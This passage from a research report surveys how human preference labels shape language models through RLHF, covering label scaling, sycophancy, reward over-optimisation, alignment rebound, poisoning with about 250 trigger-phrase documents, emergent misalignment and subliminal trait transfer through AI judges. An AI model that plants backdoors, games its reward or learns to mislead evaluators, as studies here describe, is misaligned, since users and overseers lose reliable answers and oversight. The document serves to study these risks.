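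Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold gain, with one million labels matching a billion collected offline. They got this figure by fitting a curve to their win rates and extending it. For offline RLHF, the curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. Unlike the tenfold gain, which is an experimental result, the thousandfold gain is a guess about what happens well outside the range anyone has tested.

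### How quickly the returns diminish

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a developer can gain from a given number of labels if it chooses the comparisons in advance. In their mathematical model, the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the model move from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence. If K is the smaller of the two, more labels achieve nothing until the developer lets the model move further. If log M is smaller, letting the model move further brings no more improvement and risks making it worse, because training starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

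Because of the logarithm, extra labels add little improvement. Taken literally and ignoring constants, the formula implies that doubling the improvement from 600 labels would take 600⁴ labels, or about 130 billion.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. A small reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the large one scored the picks. For the smallest reward model, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, and a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which of the two curves is right, but returns diminish steeply under both. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third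 of the labels, although the curve fitted slightly less well.

The experiment is limited in that the researchers selected among responses or reweighted them rather than training a language model. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore shows what happens when the number of labels and the variety of prompts grow together. A developer that collected more labels on the same few prompts might see its returns fall even faster.

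This result doesn't contradict the DeepMind experiment. Aouad and colleagues assume that pairs are chosen for comparison with no knowledge of the responses' quality, whereas information-directed exploration uses each batch of labels to choose the next comparisons. They list such adaptive collection as future work.

Other studies also find that the quantity of feedback alone is a poor guide to how much a model changes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular preference datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, did no better than one trained on the project's own curated mixture. In *VaPR* (2025), researchers trained models that handle both images and text on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 preference pairs. All the models improved with more data, but those built on LLaVA gained a lot from the first 3,000 pairs and less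 after that, while the stronger Qwen models gained little from the same 3,000 pairs and more later on.

### What early experiments found

In LIMA, the 2023 project that measured agreement between labellers, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples of good answers. The model learned to imitate these examples, and the project used no preference labels. Human judges still found its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of Alpaca 65B, a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

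The researchers then varied the data for a smaller model and had ChatGPT grade the answers. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the grades. Filtering the examples for quality, while keeping their number at 2,000, raised the average grade by about half a point on a six-point scale. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a style.

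Although LIMA used few training examples, its researchers wrote 200 of them themselves, and they acknowledged that this took significant mental effort and would be hard to scale up. Alpaca used 52 times as many examples, but its developers didn't necessarily put in 52 times as much effort, because a program could have produced many of Alpaca's examples in the time a person took to write one of LIMA's.

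*LIMIT* (2023) found that this result depended on how the models were evaluated. When GPT-4 judged the answers, models trained on the LIMA examples did better than models trained on much larger sets of instructions, but they did worse on standard tests such as MMLU, which covers academic subjects. The researchers then trained models on 1,000 to 5,000 examples that more closely resembled the tests. Those models matched the ones trained on the full datasets on the tests but did poorly when GPT-4 judged them. In both cases, a few thousand examples were enough to match or beat the larger datasets on one kind of evaluation, and the content of the examples determined which kind.

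RLHF itself also seemed to bring diminishing returns as it was scaled up. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters. They had over 200,000 prompts for training the language models, but results in mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept rising. Larger models also benefited less. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the smallest language model and 1.9% for the largest.

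An existing reward model, however, can score responses to any number of prompts without further human work, so adding prompts is not the same as adding human labels. Hou and colleagues found better returns when they increased the data used to train the reward model. They trained it to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, and its usefulness rose almost linearly as they added problems. Adding new problems also helped more than adding further solutions to the old ones.

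In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found why more prompts can fail to help. At ByteDance, they added five million new prompts to an original one million, and the model did no better. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the language model's response above a reference answer that was supposed to be very good. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference answers and contained patterns that raised the score. Training on the original prompts and only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores improved the results, and was more effective than using the lowest 20% or 50%.

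The pessimistic conclusions drawn in 2024 about adding more human feedback now look too broad. Hou and colleagues used a fixed reward model, so additional prompts gave the language model more opportunities to exploit the same mistakes in the reward model. The DeepMind researchers kept updating theirs with labels on the language model's latest responses, and performance kept improving as they added labels. This suggests the levelling off was at least partly a limit of the method and not of human feedback in general. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Hou and colleagues measured mathematics and coding while the DeepMind researchers measured simulated preferences, and a model can win more preference comparisons without solving more problems.

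### An experiment with architects

Simulated labellers are convenient because researchers can ask them hundreds of thousands of questions. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) instead used feedback from real people to train small language models at Autodesk, a design software company, to lay out the floors of apartment buildings. Practising architects rated and ranked four layouts for each building outline, then corrected the best one. This produced 10,000 corrected layouts for the models to imitate and 90,000 preference pairs for training a reward model.

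The researchers retrained a 600-million-parameter model on increasing amounts of this feedback, from 1,500 to 9,000 examples in steps of 1,500. Performance generally improved and the gains tended to shrink, as the other studies would suggest. But the two largest gains came at 3,000 examples and at 9,000, the final step, especially on the outlines of real buildings.

The late jump is hard to interpret because the researchers added the feedback in the order they had collected it. They had retrained the model between rounds, so in later rounds the architects were looking at better layouts. The last 1,500 examples may have helped because they added to the total, or because correcting a fairly good layout teaches the model something that correcting a bad one doesn't. The researchers acknowledge this and say the experiment reflects how feedback accumulates in practice. If they had shuffled the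 examples first, they could have separated the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of when it was collected.

Another of their experiments better isolates the influence of the architects' preferences. Some rewards in FLOORA come from a program that checks, for example, whether rooms overlap or extend beyond the building. The researchers trained matching models with and without the reward model that had learned the architects' preferences. On real building outlines, the 600-million-parameter model passed all the automatic checks on its first attempt 24% of the time before any feedback, and 37% after imitating the architects' corrections. Training with the programmed rewards then raised this to 75%, and adding the learned preferences raised it to 79%. Someone who knew only that the developers had collected 90,000 preference pairs and that the pass rate had risen from 24% to 79%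 would probably greatly overestimate the preferences' effect.

The checks don't measure everything architects care about, so the researchers also had an AI judge compare the layouts. The judge had agreed with the architects on 77.5% of pairs. It increasingly favoured the models trained with the architects' preferences as the models got larger. At the smallest size, 410 million parameters, it favoured the model trained without them, so the preference data apparently made that model slightly worse even though it improved larger ones. Hou and colleagues found the reverse trend with larger models, perhaps because their reward models stayed the same size, while FLOORA's grew along with its language models.

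Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also had to decide how much weight to give the learned preferences relative to the programmed rewards. When they used the preference score without scaling it down, it overwhelmed the other rewards, and the average score for correct geometry was 0.38 out of 1. The scaling they eventually chose raised it to 0.85. However, results hardly changed over a fourfold range of moderate scalings.

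### When a label count is a good guide

The number of labels is a reasonable guide to influence if everything else stays the same. Suppose a developer trains the same starting model twice, with the same method and the same β, on labels from equally accurate people who compared randomly chosen responses. The model trained on 50,000 labels should reflect the labellers' preferences better than the one trained on 5,000, though not nearly ten times better. Two companies are unlikely to match on all these points, so the company that reports more labels may well have a model that its labellers influenced less.

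The count must also include only labels that people supplied. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on 500 labels, with the language model's internal activity as input, and then using it to label the rest of the data. Models trained on the original labels needed between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to outperform this method. A developer using it could report tens of thousands of labels when people had supplied 500. Those 500 would have had more influence than usual, but the total would greatly exaggerate the human work.

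Within a single project, a developer can measure how influence grows by training on a random quarter of the labels, then half, then all of them. If the model behaves the same way after a quarter, the other three-quarters had little influence on that behaviour. The labels as a whole may still have had a large influence, nearly all of it from the first quarter. To find out, the developer would need to train a model without any of the labels, as the FLOORA researchers did when they left out the learned preferences.

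The effect of more feedback can also differ between behaviours. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples, an increase of only 3%, and the share of excellent replies in longer conversations rose from 45% to 76%. A developer who says labellers made a model more careful with medical questions should therefore report how many of the labels were about medical questions.

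## Whose judgment do the labels carry into the model?

Labellers comparing answers to medical questions may have picked the more accurate ones, or just the longer or more agreeable ones, and the number of labels doesn't show which. A reward model learns to give high scores to whatever set the chosen answers apart from the rejected ones, including features the labellers never thought about.

### What the labels favour

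On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people ask two language models the same question and vote for the better answer. Developers use the votes to train and compare models. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct, and the winning response often contained unsafe material.

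The researchers could discover that refusals mattered without suspecting it in advance. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network described each pair using about four features from a fixed set of 32. A language model then read pairs in which a feature was prominent and put the feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning against another of equal length.

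Together, the features captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could predict about people's choices. The features only correlate with those choices, so a feature may not be why anyone chose a response, but a reward model can still learn it. The researchers studied seven datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
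| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

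A developer that combines LMArena with HH-RLHF has more labels, but the two sets train a model toward opposite responses to dangerous requests, so their effects may partly cancel out.

The result for sustainability is odd, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even where it is relevant. The annotators would then have influenced the model in a direction few of them intended.

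Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and asked GPT-4o why the person had probably preferred the winner. It gave 4,469 different reasons, and 21 broad categories covered more than 89% of them. Clarity came up in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. These are GPT-4o's guesses, though, and the researchers asked it for *stylistic* reasons, which may be why accuracy came third. Fifty human raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing about other people's choices.

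Movva and colleagues had a better check, because some Community Alignment annotators had explained their own choices. An AI judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the features the autoencoder found in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

### Changing the effect without new labels

Someone who knows what a dataset favours can change its effect without collecting more labels. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested whether it scored safe responses above unsafe ones. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer, and accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics or following instructions. They tested only the reward model, so we don't know how much safer a chatbot trained with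 it would be.

Choosing which labels to train on can affect a model just as much. Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned language models only on comparisons that GPT-4o had put in one category. Training on the roughly 1,400 "concise" comparisons cut response length by 60%. Thoroughness came up more than twice as often as conciseness in the full dataset, so training on all the votes would probably not have had this effect. The researchers decided which of the voters' preferences the model would learn.

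Labellers could also correct what a model infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out that a choice is usually compatible with many reasons. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes rather than a name that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible. Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option, condenses these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and finds the matching directions in the preference model's numbers. People can then read and edit statements about what they seem to like.

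The researchers tested this with about 450 people judging moral dilemmas and another 450 choosing films. Using only the named dimensions predicted people's other choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than using the same number of random ones. For moral dilemmas, letting people remove wrong inferences added another 4.5 points. For films it added nothing, but participants still clearly preferred the edited summary of their tastes, so a person's approval of a summary doesn't show that it is more accurate. The researchers also found dimensions for chatbot responses, but these covered only 6% of the variation between responses, and nobody has tested whether editing them helps.

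### When labellers disagree

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between paired AI responses. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers and annotators had agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is error and some is taste. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators, unlike the majority, preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. Whether such a minority has any visible influence on the model depends on β, the weight the developer gives to the penalty for differing from the reference model. Suppose labellers choose paragraphs over lists 18% of the time and the reference model uses each format half the time. At β = 1, the trained model would write paragraphs 18% of the time, matching the labellers. At β = 0.5 it would do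 so about 5% of the time, and at β = 0.25 almost never.

Labellers may also be unsure of their own reasons. In a fifth of Wu's trials, the page that asked people to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the time. One participant picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then described the substitute as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that the labeller had a settled reason for choosing. This doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation.

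Wu also trained reward models on labels after reversing some of them at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a developer would be unlikely to notice. Reversing between 16% and 33%, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Mistakes on close calls did far more damage than mistakes on easy pairs. When half the labels were reversed, the data no longer indicated which response was better, but scores still tended to rise with length, and more strongly than with clean labels. A language model trained on those scores could have become wordier even if no one had preferred longer answers.

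### Agreement with the user

A labeller who shares a user's mistaken belief, or just likes a pleasant tone, may prefer an answer that agrees with that belief. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that labellers in HH-RLHF were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the tendency worse. Let p be how often the reference model agrees with a user's false belief. In this report's notation, the change in that rate after ideal RLHF is

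p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over responses that don't agree, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model never agrees with the false belief, p is zero and nothing changes.

A small bias among labellers can have a large effect. Suppose they choose the answer that agrees with a false belief 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.2 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If the reference model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time, the trained model would do so 65% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β = 0.05. Collecting a million more labels from the same people would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

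*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't fully separate "better" from "more agreeable". That seems too strong, because if labellers checked the facts and reliably chose corrections, training would reduce agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that stops agreement from increasing while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. To use it, the developer needs a way to detect agreement but doesn't need new labels.

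### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward over-optimisation happens when training keeps improving a model's score after the quality people wanted has begun to fall. Suppose labellers often prefer longer answers because those answers contain more useful detail. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. At first, training makes the answers both longer and more useful. Eventually they are longer than nearly anything the labellers compared, and the extra length is padding. The reward model still scores them higher, so training keeps making them longer.

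Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of n responses, the large model's score followed

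R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. A developer who goes twice as far as the best point therefore loses the entire gain.

Random error alone wouldn't produce this fall. If a score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, half of any increase in the score comes from higher quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. The fall means some of the reward model's errors are systematic, as in the example of length.

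More labels help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance, and beyond that point more data gave better results and less over-optimisation. Going over the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. However, in Aouad and colleagues' formula, the distance the model can move before over-optimisation becomes a risk grows only slowly with the number of labels.

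Some newer methods train directly on preference labels without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, and correcting for length did not prevent it.

A developer who watches only the reward model's score won't see any of this. Wu used the reward model trained with half of the labels reversed to choose among up to 64 responses. Its choices were no better than random, but the scores of the chosen responses still rose with every increase in the number of candidates.

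### Wrong answers that convince people

Human evaluators could in principle notice when the score stops matching the quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. They had 45 people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers, programming problems and questions about long stories. The evaluators had ten minutes for each program and three for each question, and earned more for correct judgments.

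RLHF raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% in one version of the story task, from 53% to 30% in the other, and from 70% to 52% for programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

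The evaluators took at least as much care after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But in the first version of the story task, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than guessing between the two options. If a developer had trained on those judgments, adding more of them would have pushed the model further towards wrong answers.

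Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and challenged the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never received the stories. The language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it makes sense that it learned to give answers that only sounded correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy was barely better than guessing, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text.

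Chandna and colleagues told Wen's team that the stories had been cut short. The team's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Chandna's team did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

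It seems fair to keep the half of the original result showing that evaluators accepted more wrong answers while working just as hard. Stable effort therefore does not guarantee stable judgment. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect would be as large. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem when developers reward a model for changing people's beliefs without specifying how it may do so.

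### Who holds the influence?

To build a preference dataset, someone writes a prompt, one or more models generate two responses, and a labeller picks one. The labeller controls only the last step and can't express a preference about anything the two responses share, so if both refuse, the labeller can't choose one that helps.

Two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied show how much the second step matters. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's developers took responses from 21 different models, and these differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. The developers' choice of how to generate responses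 therefore affected which preferences the annotators could express.

Developers also control the conditions in which labellers work. In Wen and colleagues' story task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. Evaluators with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time, even before the model was trained with RLHF. The time limit may not explain the whole difference, because the groups could also pool their judgments. Still, a company that imposes such a limit is partly choosing what its labels will reward, because a plausible answer is easier to recognise in three minutes than a correct one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes also auditing labels for shifts in a labeller's state that change their choices.

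Individual labellers usually have little influence, since removing one person from a group of hundreds would barely change the reward model. Together they can have a lot, especially if they share a habit that nobody anticipated, such as the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. Even then, the developer can reverse their votes, drop them or give them less weight, while the labellers have no such control over the developer's choices.

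### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also write down what they want and have an AI system apply it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses using a short list of principles, and its choices replace some of the human labels. A developer who rewrites one principle can have the AI judge relabel the whole dataset, which would take human labellers months. Someone who writes a single sentence could then influence the model's behaviour more than thousands of labellers do.

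Some indirect evidence suggests that a short text can do this much. The rule that Movva and colleagues applied to the LMArena votes, to prefer a refusal over unsafe content, fits in a sentence. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's edits to written statements helped most when the model had seen only a few of their choices. The advantage faded as the model saw more choices, so a text may mainly reduce the number of labels needed instead of adding something that labels can't supply.

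A short text can also leave out important preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to compress existing preference labels into a few principles that people can inspect. When Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, it found fewer of the significant preferences and missed the LMArena votes for unsafe answers. A developer who replaced the votes with the resulting principles might have got a safer model, but only because the method happened to miss the votes for unsafe answers.

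The AI judge also influences the model, because it has to interpret the principles. "Choose the less harmful response" doesn't specify whether a frank answer about drug doses is harmful, and the judge's decision will depend on its own training, including labels that other people supplied earlier. A developer could separate the judge's influence from that of the principles by changing one at a time.

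AI judges aren't necessarily steadier than people, either. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and pressed them to change it, half the models tested switched at least 91% of the time. A developer who shows each pair to a judge once, without arguing, would avoid that pressure but could still make ordinary mistakes in processing the results. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of ratings by GPT-4, had a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

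## Can a little data outweigh a large training effort?

Labellers' judgments have no lasting influence if later training removes their effect, even if they reach the model intact. Companies that buy or download a model often train it again on their own data. This can weaken earlier safety training, even when nobody intends it to. But in some experiments, a few hundred documents noticeably changed a model that had been trained on billions of words of other text.

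### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why safety training is fragile by treating a language model as a text compressor. If a model gives the next word probability p, a program can store that word in −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict its data better therefore also trains it to compress that data into fewer bits.

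A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Suppose it trains on 1,000 pretraining documents and one alignment document, meaning an example of the behaviour its developers want. A change that saves one bit on each pretraining document reduces the total compressed length, even if it adds 900 bits to the alignment document.

Ji and colleagues call a model *elastic* if, after alignment training, a simple procedure with a much smaller dataset can bring it back close to where it started. They expect an elastic model to resist alignment at first and to rebound faster the further alignment has moved it. Their theorem considers a pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a third, smaller still, that disturbs the model. They interpret it with a formula like the one for springs joined end to end:

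size of dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from it ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance should move the model about 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

The theorem assumes that the datasets are statistically independent and that the probabilities of responses in all of them follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers say still needs empirical study. It also treats the model as if it trained on all the data together, ignoring the order of training. In practice, alignment comes last, and dataset size alone does not easily explain the success of LIMA's 1,000 examples. The published definitions are also inconsistent, because the score in the theorem rises when compression improves, but the researchers interpret a rise as a decline. The experiments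 are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the theorem is.

In one experiment, researchers saved three copies of a model at different points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies on the responses of later ones, and later copies on the responses of earlier ones. The later copies had a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the extra training the later copies had already received may have made this kind of text easier to fit.

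The rebound experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. In this case the larger effort left less of the intended behaviour. Safety tests showed a similar pattern.

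As the theory predicts, the initial fall was faster in larger models, in tests at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also faster after more pretraining, in versions of one model trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But the researchers didn't check whether the effect changes in proportion to the size of the datasets. They also got a rebound when they put the negative reviews first, so the rebound was not specific to good behaviour.

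### What remains after a reversal

The variety of the alignment data also matters. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide the change during fine-tuning into a push from the new data and a rebound that depends on how the model already responds. In the simplest version of their formula, the pull on a well-behaved model is proportional to

s × Σ pᵢ²

where s is the probability that the model behaves as intended and pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token when it does. If a model always starts a refusal with the same word, the sum for that first word is 1. If it uses ten openings equally often, the sum is 0.1, so the pull is a tenth as strong.

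Researchers trained models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the more repetitive sets lost their safety training faster, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Thousands of near-identical refusals could therefore have a less durable effect than the same number of varied ones.

Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training can still affect a model after its visible effect has gone. They trained a model towards a behaviour, trained it back until its score roughly matched the original, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. This happened with the tone of reviews, safety and harmful behaviour. Testing only the model's behaviour after the second round would not have revealed that the first round still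 affected how it would respond to more training. The experiments trained models of up to eight billion parameters to imitate example responses, so RLHF on a large commercial model may work differently.

### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets protect a model from a fixed number of bad documents, as they would if influence depended on a dataset's share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

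The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

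A likely reason is that the clean text didn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it didn't train the model to respond to the trigger differently. This also makes the result compatible with elasticity. A response to one rare phrase hardly affects how well the model predicts the rest of its pretraining data, so the larger dataset does little to weaken that response.

The figure of 250 may not apply to behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues also planted a switch from English to German, which slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They didn't test whether planted behaviour survives post-training, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported that it can, in an experiment on a model that uses software tools. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes a defence, which is to rewrite training text before a model learns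 from it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, compared with 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the difference came from the code's apparent purpose.

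Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models and wrote 240 new test prompts. One prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code finished the sentence with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect as the difference between these two versions of each model, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour somewhat.

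GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, three did in one run, and seven did in neither. The two affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, so the effect may be more of a concern for the large models that companies deploy.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last check before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill. Much of the training in those runs added little to the intended skill and introduced the unwanted behaviour. However, they considered a stopping point safe if the two versions showed no statistically significant difference, so a small amount of misalignment could go undetected.

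Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already contains. The *Persona Subspace* study found a small set of internal directions shared by misaligned models from four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If fine-tuning does work this way, a few thousand examples have a large effect partly because pretraining has already produced most of what they strengthen.

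### Traits in data that look unrelated

Inspecting a model's training data doesn't always reveal what the model will learn. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model can acquire a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data the teacher produced, even when the data have no apparent connection to the trait. In the best-known example, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. After training on the numbers, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although nothing in its data mentions cats.

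*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the student's internal activity. Removing that direction eliminated nearly all of the acquired trait. The numbers seem to differ very slightly from those an ordinary model would produce, and training on many of them moves the student in the same internal direction as the instruction moved the teacher. This would also explain why the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

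In the version most relevant to oversight, Kim and Choi (2026, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*) gave the trait to an AI judge instead of a teacher. The judge scored texts that the student wrote, which were unrelated to the trait, and the scores served as the student's reward. The student never saw anything the judge had written, but it could still acquire the trait if the judge tended to give higher scores to texts whose reinforcement also moved the student towards the trait. A developer who replaces human labellers with an AI judge could therefore pass on a preference that appears neither in the written principles nor in any text that the judge scored.

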